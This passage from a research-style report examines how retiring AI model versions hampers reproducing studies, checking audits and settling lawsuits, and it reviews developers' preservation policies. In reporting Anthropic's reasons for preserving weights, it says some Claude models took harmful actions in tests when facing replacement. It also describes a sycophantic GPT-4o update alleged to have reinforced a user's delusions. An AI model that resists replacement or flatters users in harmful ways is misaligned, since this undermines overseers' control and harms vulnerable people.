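| Finding security flaws in code | About two-thirds of the figures matched | Partly reproduced |
| Extracting structure from computer logs | 25 of 32 figures matched | Partly reproduced |

These results don't show that the original papers were wrong. In at least three of the five, the released code didn't specify a snapshot, so the team had to choose one, such as `gpt-4-0613` or `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125`, and that choice could explain a different result. Some of the figures also varied between runs. In the study of security flaws, the precision of one configuration (the share of its warnings that were correct) ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 identical runs, so even an exact repeat of the original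 experiment could produce a quite different figure.

Retired models were rarely the reason a study couldn't be run. Of the 85 papers, 35 had published no code or data, and another 15 had published too little to use. Thirty-five didn't report their prompts. Of the 18 studies the team tried to rerun, six had missing files and six had problems with software versions, and some had both.

Five of the 18 studies used models that had since been retired. Two of them still ran because part of each experiment used an available model. One of these two, the code-summarising study, had relied mostly on a Codex model whose shutdown affected roughly 100 papers. The other three of the five didn't run, but each also had faulty code or depended on an outdated external service, so none of the 13 studies that failed to run had a retired model as its only recorded problem.

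Retirement still matters. Angermeir and colleagues did their work about a year after the conferences, when GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were still online. At least four of the five successful reruns used one of those two models, so the same exercise would probably fail today even with perfect code. The team chose not to contact the original researchers, who might have been able to supply some of the missing files but not a hosted model. Money was not much of an obstacle, since 30 repetitions of a typical study cost $30 to $40.

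A larger survey, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025), examined 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found versioning problems in 32.2% of them. The share rose from 12.5% in 2022 to 40.8% in 2025. These problems include datasets and software libraries without version numbers, so the share of papers that failed to identify the model itself may be lower. The trend is uncertain because the 2025 papers all come from top conferences, while the earlier ones come from a wider mix of venues. But top conferences are presumably stricter, so the change in venues is unlikely to explain the rise.

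### Old results and present-tense claims

A study of a retired model can't be rerun exactly, but its findings can still be correct. If GPT-4o answered 68% of a set of questions correctly in September 2024, that remains true after the model is retired. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, contrasts this kind of statement with "large language models achieve 68%", which turns one measurement into a claim about a changing group of models and may become false as they change. Findings about people, such as how far students trust a chatbot, may remain valid longer than model scores.

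Many papers make the second kind of claim. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to classify more than 18,000 papers that evaluate AI in medicine, law, education and other fields. After correcting for classification errors, they estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. In 9% of the papers from 2025, the most capable model tested was GPT-3.5 or older. They note that conclusions based on older models aren't necessarily wrong. They didn't rerun any of the evaluations, so they don't know how many of the conclusions would change with a newer model.

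Retiring a model makes it harder to find out whether an old result was a mistake. For example, the code-translation study reported a success rate of 79.9%, but the best of the 15 reruns reached 56%. The original researchers may have made an error or used a snapshot that was better at this task. If they had named the snapshot and it were still online, anyone could check which for a few hundred dollars.

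Even when a paper names its model, critics often have little time to test it before it is retired. Iacono examined 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026 and found that the newest model in each had been out for a median of 281 days at publication. For the 25 journal articles, the median was 395 days. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available for 427 days, so a typical journal article about it would have left readers about a month to run their own tests. Iacono chose the 40 studies for variety, so they don't represent the whole field.

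### What authors are asked to report

There are now several checklists of what researchers should record. Park (2024) presented MI-CLEAR-LLM, a short list for medical studies that covers the model's identity, the prompts' wording and how researchers handled random variation in the answers. TRIPOD-LLM, also from 2024, has 19 main items and 50 sub-items. Software engineers published guidelines in 2025 under which researchers should report the model's version and configuration.

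Gringras and Salahshoor argue that the medical checklists don't fully cover the most common type of study, in which researchers test an existing model on a task. They propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, on which researchers would report the snapshot, the test date, the type of access, the tools available to the model and whether its reasoning mode was on. Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require the full version string, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, as clinical researchers have to report the lot numbers of drugs.

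The test date is useful when researchers used an alias or a chat app. If a paper gives only "GPT-4o" as the model but dates the tests to October 2024, readers can at least rule out the November snapshot.

Compliance is poor. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed radiology papers, and *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed early papers on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table compares their figures with those from the other reviews. A dash means the review has no comparable figure.

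| Review | Papers | Gave the version | Gave the test date | Gave settings such as temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloccu and colleagues | 212, up to October 2023 | 29% | – | – |
| Suh and colleagues | 246, up to December 2024 | 28% | 36% | 17% |
| Angermeir and colleagues | 85, from 2024 | – | – | 34% |
| Gringras and Salahshoor | 4,757 full texts, 2022–2026 | – | 18% | – |
| Iacono | 40, from 2025–2026 | 18% | – | – |

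The reviews don't all count the same thing. Balloccu and colleagues accepted the dates of the experiments in place of a version if the researchers had used the ChatGPT website. An earlier review of 159 studies in leading medical journals, which Gringras and Salahshoor cite, found that 97% reported the version and 51% the date. Because the 97% is so far above the other figures, the reviewers probably accepted a label such as "GPT-4", which doesn't identify a snapshot.

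Settings matter more as models gain more of them. Many newer models can reason at length before answering, and users can often choose how much they reason. Of 524 papers on such models, only 21% reported whether reasoning was on.

So far there is little sign that the checklists have helped. Suh and colleagues compared radiology papers from before and after the publication of TRIPOD-LLM in July 2024. The share that gave the exact model version rose only from 26.6% to 28.7%, and the share that gave the full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. But the review ended in December 2024, five months after the checklist came out, so many of the later papers were probably written before then.

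Checks by conferences have had mixed results too. Some software-engineering conferences award badges to papers after reviewers examine their code and data. Siddiq and colleagues found versioning problems in half of the 34 papers from 2025 that had a badge. Angermeir and colleagues examined papers with a badge for reusable materials and found that about half no longer met the badge's requirements a year later. Gringras and Salahshoor propose that funders make research grants conditional on reporting these details and pay for API access.

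## What can be checked or disputed once the version is gone?

Even a study that follows every reporting checklist becomes harder to check when the provider retires the model it tested, and how much harder depends on the finding. If an auditor reports that a chatbot once gave out a private person's home address, readers can still look at the saved answer. But a sceptic who doubts that the chatbot refuses 12% of medical questions will want to ask it more of them, which is no longer possible.

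### Findings that need the model

Michaelov and colleagues sorted research goals by the access they require. Their framework covers closed models in general, which outsiders can reach only through a chat window or an API. The last column of the table applies the framework to a retired model.

| Kind of finding | Example | Is a closed model enough? | What remains after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
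| Existence proof | The model once gave out a home address | Yes | The saved answer |
| Solution that others can verify | A mathematical proof | Yes | The solution, which anyone can still check |
| Rate or score | It refused 12% of questions | Only if the version stays fixed and available | The saved answers, but no new ones |
| Comparison | It refuses more than a rival does | Only if outsiders can also separate the model from the system around it | Saved answers from both models |
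| Cause, inferred from behaviour | It refuses because of one word in the prompt | Only if the API also reveals enough, such as token probabilities | The experiments already on file |
| Cause, traced inside the model | One internal component triggers refusals | No | Whatever the developer recorded |

Michaelov and colleagues are strict about rates because they consider research whose conclusions should hold for future runs. An auditor who claims only that a model refused 120 of 1,000 questions in March can support that claim with good records. But anyone who wants to change part of the test, such as the questions, the settings or one word in a prompt, needs the model itself.

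A transcript showing that a model gave a harmful answer is hard to refute by rerunning the test. Suppose the answer appears on average once in 20,000 attempts. A developer that repeats the prompt 1,000 times has a 95% chance of never seeing it, so failing to reproduce it is weak evidence against the original transcript. But the transcript doesn't show how often the answer appears.

### Can a transcript prove which model wrote it?

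A saved answer does not prove on its own that the retired model gave it, because anyone can type or edit a text file. The model name, time and response number saved with the answer are just as easy to alter. Even an honest auditor can record only what the API returned. Sarkar, who ranked open models on a commercial host, acknowledges requesting them by name without being able to verify which weights produced the answers.

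Outside evidence can help verify a saved transcript. The provider can look for the conversation in its own logs, if it has kept them, and a second auditor may have saved similar answers at the time. A hash commitment can show that nobody has changed the transcript since a certain date, but not that the model wrote the answers in it.

A developer may accept that its model produced a text but dispute how the text was obtained. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, it attached examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI's reply, quoted in The Decoder's *The New York Times allegedly paid someone to hack OpenAI's models*, took for granted that ChatGPT had produced the text. OpenAI objected that the examples had taken "tens of thousands of attempts" and deceptive prompts that exploited a bug, and that the prompts had included parts of the articles.

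OpenAI then wanted the Times to show how many tries the examples had taken. According to Courthouse News, a lawyer for the newspaper answered that it would not rely on that work, because the case was about how the average user uses ChatGPT. The argument continued in March 2026, when OpenAI asked the judge for the underlying prompts and outputs and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on the exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). An auditor can prepare for such a challenge by saving every attempt, including the failures.

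### What 293 saved outputs could settle

Sarkar's study is a good test of how much can be checked from saved outputs. Sarkar asked models to list the parts of a prompt several times and measured how well the lists agreed. The measurements ran from 30 May to 11 June 2026. By 17 August the host had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models named in the study, some of which Sarkar had tried only as substitutes. Sarkar then audited seven of the study's claims and assumptions, and only one remained strongly supported.

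| Claim or assumption | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-oss:120b` is the least consistent model | Holds | Saved measurements, resampled |
| `minimax-m2.1` is the most consistent | Not supported | Saved measurements, resampled |
| The ranking doesn't depend on how repeated campaigns are merged | It does | Saved measurements, merged differently |
| Results settle down after a certain number of runs | Depends on how one setting is read | Saved outputs |
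| A consistent answer is a correct one | Not supported | Saved outputs, compared with the known structure |
| DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models are inaccessible | Withdrawn | The test program and trials of other models |
| Others can rerun the study | No | New requests to the host |

The check for correctness shows why raw outputs are more useful than scores. Sarkar's prompts contained labelled parts, so the saved lists could be compared with the labels without sending new requests. Nearly one in five of the parts that models marked as copied matched no label in the prompt. A table of consistency scores could not have shown this. Sarkar estimates that half the paper could not have been checked if only summaries had survived. But one of the eight ranked models has no saved outputs, because Sarkar added the option to save them partway through.

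Five of the seven verdicts came from saved data. The other two involved new requests to the host, so Sarkar slightly overstates the case in saying that none needed new measurements. In one of those two, a causal claim failed because the model was no longer available.

DeepSeek V3.1 returned nothing usable in 27 attempts, and Sarkar concluded in an earlier version of the study that such models were structurally inaccessible. Sarkar later noticed that the test program stopped waiting after 60 seconds and logged the failure as a lost connection. Models that reason at length before answering can take longer than that, and one current model needed 78 seconds. Retesting DeepSeek V3.1 with a longer limit might have shown whether the time limit caused the failures, but the host had retired the model on 15 July. Sarkar withdrew the claim and left the cause unresolved.

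DeepSeek V3.1 has open weights, so anyone with enough hardware could still run it. Running it would show whether the model can do the task, but not why it failed on the original host in June.

### An auditor reports 12% and the developer 4%

Take an invented dispute about a retired model. An auditor counted 120 refusals in 1,000 questions about medicines and household chemicals. The developer's system card reports 40 refusals in 1,000 questions on the same subjects. The gap is 8 percentage points, and its standard error is

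√(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) = 0.012

or 1.2 points. The gap is more than six times as large, so chance can't explain it. If both sides kept only their totals, the dispute ends there.

If the auditor saved the questions and answers, outsiders can test several explanations without the model:

- **Scoring.** The auditor may have counted answers that gave the information after a long warning. Suppose someone rescores all 1,000 answers by the developer's rule and the count falls by 75. The rate is then 4.5%, which is compatible with the developer's 4%.
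- **Safety filter.** Suppose 80 of the 120 refusals carry the field that marks a classifier's decision. The model itself wrote only 40, and the developer may have tested it without the classifier. This doesn't prove that the model's own rate was 4%, since it might have refused some of the other 80 questions too.
- **Mix of questions.** Suppose half of the auditor's questions were about medicines, with 2% refused, and half about chemicals, with 22% refused. A set with 90% medicines would give 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 22% = 4%. To confirm this, outsiders need the developer's questions as well.

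Both figures could be right in each of these cases. If none of the explanations fits, someone has to run a model, and the result depends on which model they can access.

| What someone runs | Possible result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The successor | It refuses 5% of the auditor's questions | This is the successor's rate. The old model may have been just as good, or the developer may have improved it since |
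| Several open-weight models | They refuse the auditor's questions three times as often as the developer's | The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap, though the retired model may have reacted differently |
| The same snapshot on another host | It refuses 12% again | The auditor's finding holds for that host's version. A result of 4% would point to the serving setup or an error in the first test |
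| The original weights, run by the developer | They refuse 4% of the auditor's questions | This is strong evidence if outsiders can verify which weights ran and see every answer. Otherwise it is one more figure from the developer |

Only the developer can choose the last option, and it may do so in private. It can publish a rerun that gives 4% and say nothing about one that gives 12%, in which case the auditor may never learn that the test took place. Losing access to the old model also hurts an auditor who has made a mistake, because a new run on that model is often the quickest way to find the error.

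To rerun an audit faithfully, the developer needs the old filters, hidden instructions and settings as well as the weights. Even then, newer chips or software may change some answers. The developer may also lack the auditor's prompts if it has deleted its logs.

Michaelov and colleagues advise readers not to take performance claims about closed models at face value without evidence that the researchers dealt with these problems. This advice applies to the developer's 4% figure as much as to the auditor's 12%.

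### When the developer says the flaw is fixed

A developer may accept the 12% figure and reply that its new version no longer has the problem. Outsiders can check this by sending the auditor's questions to the new model. But the developer may have trained the model on those questions, so a careful auditor would write some new ones too.

Suppose the new model refuses 4% of the old questions and 9% of the new ones. The repair may have worked mainly on the published test, or the new questions may be harder and the old model would have refused 25% of them. Running the new questions on the old model would distinguish the two explanations, but that model is no longer available.

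To test later whether a repair extends beyond the published questions, an auditor can send 2,000 questions to the old model and publish only half of them. If the refusal rate in a newer model falls from 12% to 4% on the published half but stays at 12% on the other half, the repair is narrow. The unpublished questions are not completely secret, since the developer's servers processed them, but the developer would have to search for them.

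A fix can also hide earlier behaviour that matters in a lawsuit. OpenAI eventually added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted books and news articles, so a test of the current product would partly measure the filter. In March 2026 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence in the Times case, ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

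A fair sample of logs is better evidence than the old model for estimating how often ChatGPT reproduced articles in ordinary use, because logs contain what users asked. An expert with the old weights but no real prompts would have to guess what users typed.

The developer also controls the logs. In January 2025, Judge Wang of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York declined to make OpenAI keep all of them. On 13 May she ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order*, 2025), and three days later she refused to reconsider. The order ended that October (Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, 2025).

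In July 2026 the Times and other publishers, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of this evidence. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or compressed them in a way that made them unsearchable, and that it skewed a sample of 20 million by replacing millions of the logs they had requested. They also allege that OpenAI misled the court for two years about its ability to search its data. They say they learned this only when they questioned its witness a second time. These are one side's claims, but they show how much outsiders may depend on a developer's account of what data it has.

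### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

People who say that an earlier version harmed them can often use their own chat history to show what it told them. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes messages dated March and April 2025 in which GPT-4o allegedly reinforced a user's religious delusions before and after a suicide attempt. To win, plaintiffs may also have to show that the product's design caused the harm, which is much harder to establish from a transcript.

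In another case, the mother of a 24-year-old woman who died in July 2025 blames changes to the model. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT responded appropriately to the woman's distress until updates altered its behaviour. It lists GPT-4o updates in November 2024 and January 2025, the sycophantic update of April 2025 and its rollback, and further changes up to July. An expert could test this claim by replaying the same conversations many times on the versions before and after each update. Without those versions, the expert can compare saved chats from different months, but the woman's messages also changed over that period, which could explain differences in the replies.

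The plaintiffs in seven earlier cases asked a California court to handle their lawsuits together with an eighth, arguing that all involved "the same version of that product". The plaintiffs in the eighth case opposed the request. All eight cases concern GPT-4o and harms in or after April 2025. But GPT-4o was the product's name, and OpenAI kept updating the model behind it, so two plaintiffs could have used different versions. The sycophantic update also cannot explain Lines's messages from March 2025, which predate it.

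In January 2026, while lawsuits were still pending, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT by 13 February (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths*). On 3 February, a judge agreed to coordinate twelve ChatGPT cases, paused them until a new judge took over, and barred motions about the exchange of evidence in the meantime (Superior Court of California, 2026, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*).

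Experts can test GPT-4o's 2024 snapshots through the API until 14 January 2027, but they cannot test the versions ChatGPT users had in the spring and summer of 2025.

### Has anyone asked a court to preserve a model?

Published filings and press coverage of the main cases contain no sign that a party has asked a court to preserve a model's weights, or that a court has ordered it. Such a request could still exist in a court docket or in letters between lawyers that reporters haven't covered. The closest requests and orders concern other things:

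| Case | What a party sought or a court ordered | Does it preserve a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated ChatGPT cases, February 2026 | Joint handling and a temporary pause | No |
| Carrier v. OpenAI, June 2026 | Deletion of models built from vulnerable users' conversations, among other measures | No, the opposite |
| Stalking case involving GPT-4o, April 2026 | A block on one user's account | No |
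| New York Times and others v. OpenAI | Preservation of output logs, and later sanctions over deleted ones | No |
| Tremblay v. OpenAI, January 2025 | A dataset used to train GPT-4 | No |

Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports the account block, and Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports the dataset order. The Carrier complaint's request would matter most to other claimants, because if a court ordered such a model deleted at the end of one case, people with later claims would lose the chance to test it.

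The Times sought access to OpenAI's models. According to Best of AI's *OpenAI accused of trying to profit off AI model inspection in court* (2024), which summarises an Ars Technica report, OpenAI capped the number of queries the newspaper could make through an API and wanted to charge retail prices for more. The dispute was about how much a party could test a model, but a right to test is of little use if the relevant version is no longer available.

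Courts may be reluctant to go further. In January 2026 a federal judge in Texas refused to give Elon Musk's xAI access to OpenAI's source code in a competition case. The judge found that the code was irrelevant to the claims and that a party must first try to get the information without such sensitive material, according to the ruling quoted in MacTech's *OpenAI has accused Elon Musk's xAI of using messaging apps* (2026). A plaintiff who wants GPT-4o's weights would probably face a similar demand. But the model's behaviour is central to the GPT-4o cases, and an order to keep the weights would not disclose anything to the plaintiff.

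Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs* explains that American companies must preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, and that no court has set a special standard for generative AI. A plaintiff could argue that this duty already covers the weights of a model whose design is in dispute.

An expert would need more than the weights to replay a conversation. The Lines complaint describes ChatGPT's memory feature, which saves details from a user's chats and uses them in later ones. The expert would need those details as they stood at the time of the conversation, the hidden instructions, the filters and the full conversation. A request to preserve GPT-4o would therefore have to name all of these and the date of the version.

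## What have auditors and researchers asked for, and what have developers agreed to?

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Codex, its family of code-writing models, three days later. Researchers protested, and OpenAI partly relented. Researchers have since made broader and more precise requests, but developers have granted few of them.

### Codex

The main Codex model, `code-davinci-002`, also handled ordinary language well, and researchers had used it to compare prompting methods. jkronand (2023), a Twitter user writing a tutorial on these methods, complained that a year's worth of results in the field depended on it. Narayanan and Kapoor found 96 computer-science abstracts since August 2021 containing the word "Codex" on arXiv, an online archive of papers (*OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, AI Snake Oil). They considered this an undercount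 because it missed unfinished papers and those published elsewhere. But the count may also include papers that mention Codex without using it.

The notice also came while researchers were running experiments. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) reports on a study that was using Codex at the time, and says that losing the model partway through would have seriously compromised the results. Experiments with human participants take a long time, and changing models halfway through leaves two groups of participants who can't easily be compared. The paper advises other researchers to avoid proprietary models, although the alternatives may perform worse and require expensive hardware.

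OpenAI at first defended its decision to shut down Codex. Its spokesperson Logan Kilpatrick said that Codex had always been a free, limited beta, unlike the company's widely available models. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then wrote that OpenAI hadn't realised how much people liked the model and would "continue to support it for researchers", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023).

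Researchers had to apply through OpenAI's Researcher Access Program. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that applicants didn't know who counted as a researcher, how long a decision would take or how many people OpenAI would accept. OpenAI also offered the access only "for a limited period of time", without saying how long. In the end, it lasted nine months at most:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 March 2023 | OpenAI announces the shutdown |
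| 23 March 2023 | First shutdown date |
| 2 June 2023 | OpenAI reports a 15-minute outage of `code-davinci-002`, so the model is still running |
| 6 July 2023 | OpenAI announces that it will retire its older text-completion models |
| 4 January 2024 | Second shutdown date |
| 14 June 2024 | Planned retirement for existing customers on Microsoft's cloud |

OpenAI lists two shutdown dates for `code-davinci-002`, 287 days apart, and doesn't explain why. The June entry comes from OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023). In its July announcement, OpenAI (2023) said it was retiring older models partly to make better use of its computing capacity. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, customers who had set up the model before 6 July 2023 could keep using it until June 2024, so some had it five months longer than OpenAI's own users.

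Not every researcher benefited from the extension. *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023) came out in November, two months before the second shutdown date, but already describes the model as discontinued and the team's earlier paper as hard to reproduce. An undated online post, *Researchers and writers can apply for proxy access*, invited AI safety researchers and creative writers to use the model through an intermediary, which suggests that some people who wanted it couldn't get it directly.

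OpenAI has since promised longer notice, of at least six months for generally available models. Narayanan and Kapoor also warned in 2023 that OpenAI would keep snapshots of its newer models for only three months, but the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 stayed online for three years.

### Requests for stable versions

Seven months after the Codex announcement, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) recommended that developers build "research APIs" to meet researchers' needs when studying closed models. Bucknall and Trager had identified those needs by reviewing published safety research and interviewing AI researchers. The APIs would tell researchers which model they were using and provide "version stability and back-compatibility", so that work on a model could continue after newer ones came out. Developers could restrict access to trusted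 researchers working on relevant projects.

Developers may not find it easy to provide stable versions of hosted models, even if they agree to. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists stable, backward-compatible versions as a technical problem that still needs research. It also notes that developers often replace versions without users knowing.

In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) reviewed six developers for the Mozilla Foundation, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and concluded that most didn't offer clear enough versioning or enough stability for reproducible research. They counted changes to filters and other added components as part of the problem, so a developer that keeps only the weights unchanged would not fully meet their demand for "clear and accurate model versioning and stability".

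Harrington and Vermeulen also criticised the programmes through which developers give researchers access. Some offer discounted use of the API, which makes large audits cheaper. But the developer decides which applicants to accept, and can favour projects that suit its own priorities or pose less of a commercial threat. A researcher who wants to show that an old model was unsafe may therefore be less likely to be accepted. Harrington and Vermeulen want an independent body to run such a programme, which they expect would probably require action by policymakers.

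### Requests for access after retirement

Michaelov and colleagues make the most exact request for lasting access. A provider of closed models should:

- let users specify the exact version;
- commit to keeping earlier versions accessible for a reasonable period, long enough for most comparisons that researchers make in practice;
- give assurances that users can trust both of these.

As far as they know, no provider offers all of this. Several providers let users pin a snapshot, so mainly the lasting access and the assurances are missing.

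They don't say how long a "reasonable period" is, but publication times give some idea. In Iacono's sample of journal articles, the newest model tested had been out for a median of 395 days when the article appeared. If providers kept every model accessible for three years after release, readers of an article at that median would have about 700 days to check it. OpenAI kept the first GPT-4 snapshot online for about three years, so this is at least possible for an important model.

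Others want old models to remain usable for much longer. In *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history*, Johnson and Obradovich (2024) argue that developers have a reasonable interest in restricting outdated models, but that this has to be balanced against the value of preserving technology and comparing versions. Sarkar recounts that after OpenAI withdrew `text-davinci-003`, nobody could rerun the prompts from Johnson and Obradovich's own published study on that model.

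Their proposals include starting up an old model on request at the user's expense, protecting developers from penalties for offering outdated models, and having a public body or other third party host them. *AI Model History is Being Lost*, an essay on the personal website vale.rocks, shares their concern but doubts that any of this will happen. The essay gives the example of the model behind the first version of ChatGPT in 2022, which changed how the public saw AI and which nobody outside OpenAI can now test. It argues that demand for old models is too low to support a third-party host and that developers have little reason to help, because an old model can only bring them bad press.

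The essay describes published weights as the best form of preservation. It acknowledges that many people still couldn't run a large model at home, but universities and audit organisations with enough computing power could test the model without asking its developer.

Librarians have experience keeping digital files usable. A former employee of the Internet Archive and the Library of Congress, writing in Inside Higher Ed, recommends starting with standard archival practice, which includes storing copies in different places, using open formats where possible and regularly checking that files haven't changed. These steps would protect a model's weights from loss or damage, but an auditor would still need the software to run the model.

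### A version record in every response

Facchini wants providers to identify, in each API response, the model the user requested and the one that answered, and to include a fingerprint that could reveal other changes. Facchini would also require providers to announce changes, and says companies that use the model should repeat their audits when they learn of a change instead of waiting for a fixed date. A deprecation notice, a redirect or a new fingerprint would each trigger a new audit.

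A record of which model answered would have revealed Google's redirect from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, but it would not have explained the shift in Claude Fable 5.1's investment decisions, because the model name in the responses stayed the same. Only a fingerprint that covers filters, software and default settings could show that the provider had changed one of them. OpenAI is withdrawing the fingerprint it used to provide.

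These requests would help a company that wants an up-to-date audit, but they would do little for someone who thinks last year's audit was wrong, because a new audit describes the current model. That person would still need the kind of lasting access that Michaelov and colleagues propose.

### What auditors want

Most of the detailed requests for long-term access come from academics. Proposals for professional auditors and evaluators focus on how closely they can examine a model around its release.

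*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts access into levels, with the lowest intended for basic checks and finding vulnerabilities. Drawing on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it argues that evaluators should be able to query a model before release, see its written reasoning and test versions with the fewest safety restrictions. Developers would probably also need to provide checkpoints from partway through training.

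An evaluator who tests a checkpoint especially needs someone to keep it, because the public usually never gets access to that version. For example, Apollo Research tested an early Claude Opus 4 snapshot in 2025. Anthropic changed the model before releasing it, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat that test on the released model.

Security advice can conflict with long-term access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, includes time limits on access. These limits reduce opportunities for theft or misuse, but they also prevent an auditor from returning a year later to answer a critic. A developer could satisfy both concerns by ending an auditor's access after each test and agreeing in advance to renew it if someone disputes the result.

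*Model access for third-parties*, an online post, asks for outside safety researchers and auditors to get the same access to models as a developer's own staff. If this principle were applied to retired models, outside auditors could load an old model to check a claim about it whenever staff could.

Auditors may well want old versions for the same reasons academics do. But an evaluator working to a release deadline may need enough time with the new model more urgently than access to it two years later.

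### Anthropic's promise to keep weights

Anthropic made the most substantial concession on 4 November 2025, when it promised to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly internally, for at least as long as the company exists.

Anthropic gave four reasons for its gentler retirement policy. In tests, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object, and Anthropic hoped the policy would reduce this risk. Some users value a particular model even when a better one is available. Researchers can still learn from past models, especially by comparing them with newer ones. Finally, and most speculatively, the models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic did not list checking or disputing audits as a separate reason, though the research argument partly covers it.

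Anthropic called the promise a small, low-cost first step. Storing weights is much cheaper than serving them. The promise is also much narrower than what an auditor would need to repeat a test:

| What a later test would need | Does the promise cover it? |
|---|---|
| Weights of a released snapshot | Yes |
| Weights of a checkpoint that only evaluators tested | Only if Anthropic also used it significantly inside the company |
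| Filters, hidden instructions and serving software | Not mentioned |
| Access for outsiders | No, though Anthropic was exploring it for some models |
| A copy that survives if Anthropic closes | No |
| Proof that the stored weights are the ones customers used | No |

The second row could matter for Apollo's test. The promise doesn't clearly require Anthropic to keep the early Opus 4 snapshot, though Anthropic may have kept it anyway.

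In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praises the promise but criticizes its time limit, because the obligation would end if Anthropic shut down, just when the weights were most at risk. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic could arrange in advance for someone else to take over the weights if it still wasn't safe to publish them.

Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences it expressed about future models. It will keep the transcripts with an analysis of how the model was used. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who had grown attached to a model, and Anthropic did both. The analysis might help an auditor reconstruct how people used a model, but Anthropic did not promise to publish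 it or the transcripts.

### Claude Opus 3

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the whole process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat app, and to API users on request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it intends to grant requests "liberally" and encourages anyone who would find the model valuable to apply.

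For auditors, Anthropic's offer of access to Opus 3 is the closest any major closed-model developer has come to what researchers asked for in 2023. A critic of an old study of Opus 3 can ask to use the model through the API and test it with new questions. The chat app is less useful for this because it adds its own instructions and settings. Even through the API, the critic would have to consider whether Anthropic now serves the model differently.

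Anthropic's stated reasons for choosing Opus 3 were its distinctive character, its popularity with users and researchers' interest in it, not that an important audit depended on it. Anthropic also gave Opus 3 a newsletter to publish weekly essays for at least three months, acting on a wish the model had expressed in its retirement interviews. Anthropic reviews the essays before posting them but doesn't edit them.

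Anthropic said it wasn't committing to do the same for every model. It has since retired seven more, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In December 2026, Anthropic said on its deprecation page that it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point". The page doesn't mention special access to any of the seven, but such access could exist, because the page doesn't mention the arrangement for Opus 3 either. Still, a researcher who wants to test Claude Opus 4 has no published way to apply for access.

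### Other developers

OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but users objected so strongly that it restored the model as an option that same month. As with Codex, the restoration was temporary, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. In both cases, OpenAI was responding to people who had just lost a model they were using. Someone who wants to check an old audit may not discover the need until long after the model is retired, when no large group of users is left to join a protest.

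OpenAI's deprecation page doesn't include a promise to preserve weights. The company may keep them anyway, but a researcher who can't buy dedicated capacity has no guaranteed way to use a retired model.

Facchini compared OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic and the hosting company Together AI, and mentioned a commitment to preserve model weights only in Anthropic's case. Facchini was mainly looking for notice periods and changes to models, so could have missed a promise published elsewhere. But Mowshowitz wrote in November 2025 that Anthropic had gone further than any other AI lab he had seen.

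Meta and xAI have provided a stronger form of preservation for some models by publishing their weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models when it released them, and xAI published those of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, after it had moved on to newer models. But a download doesn't include everything that shaped the hosted service's answers, and publishing one version doesn't preserve the others, such as the experimental Llama 4 Maverick that earned Meta its high score on LMArena.

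### Cost, secrecy and misuse

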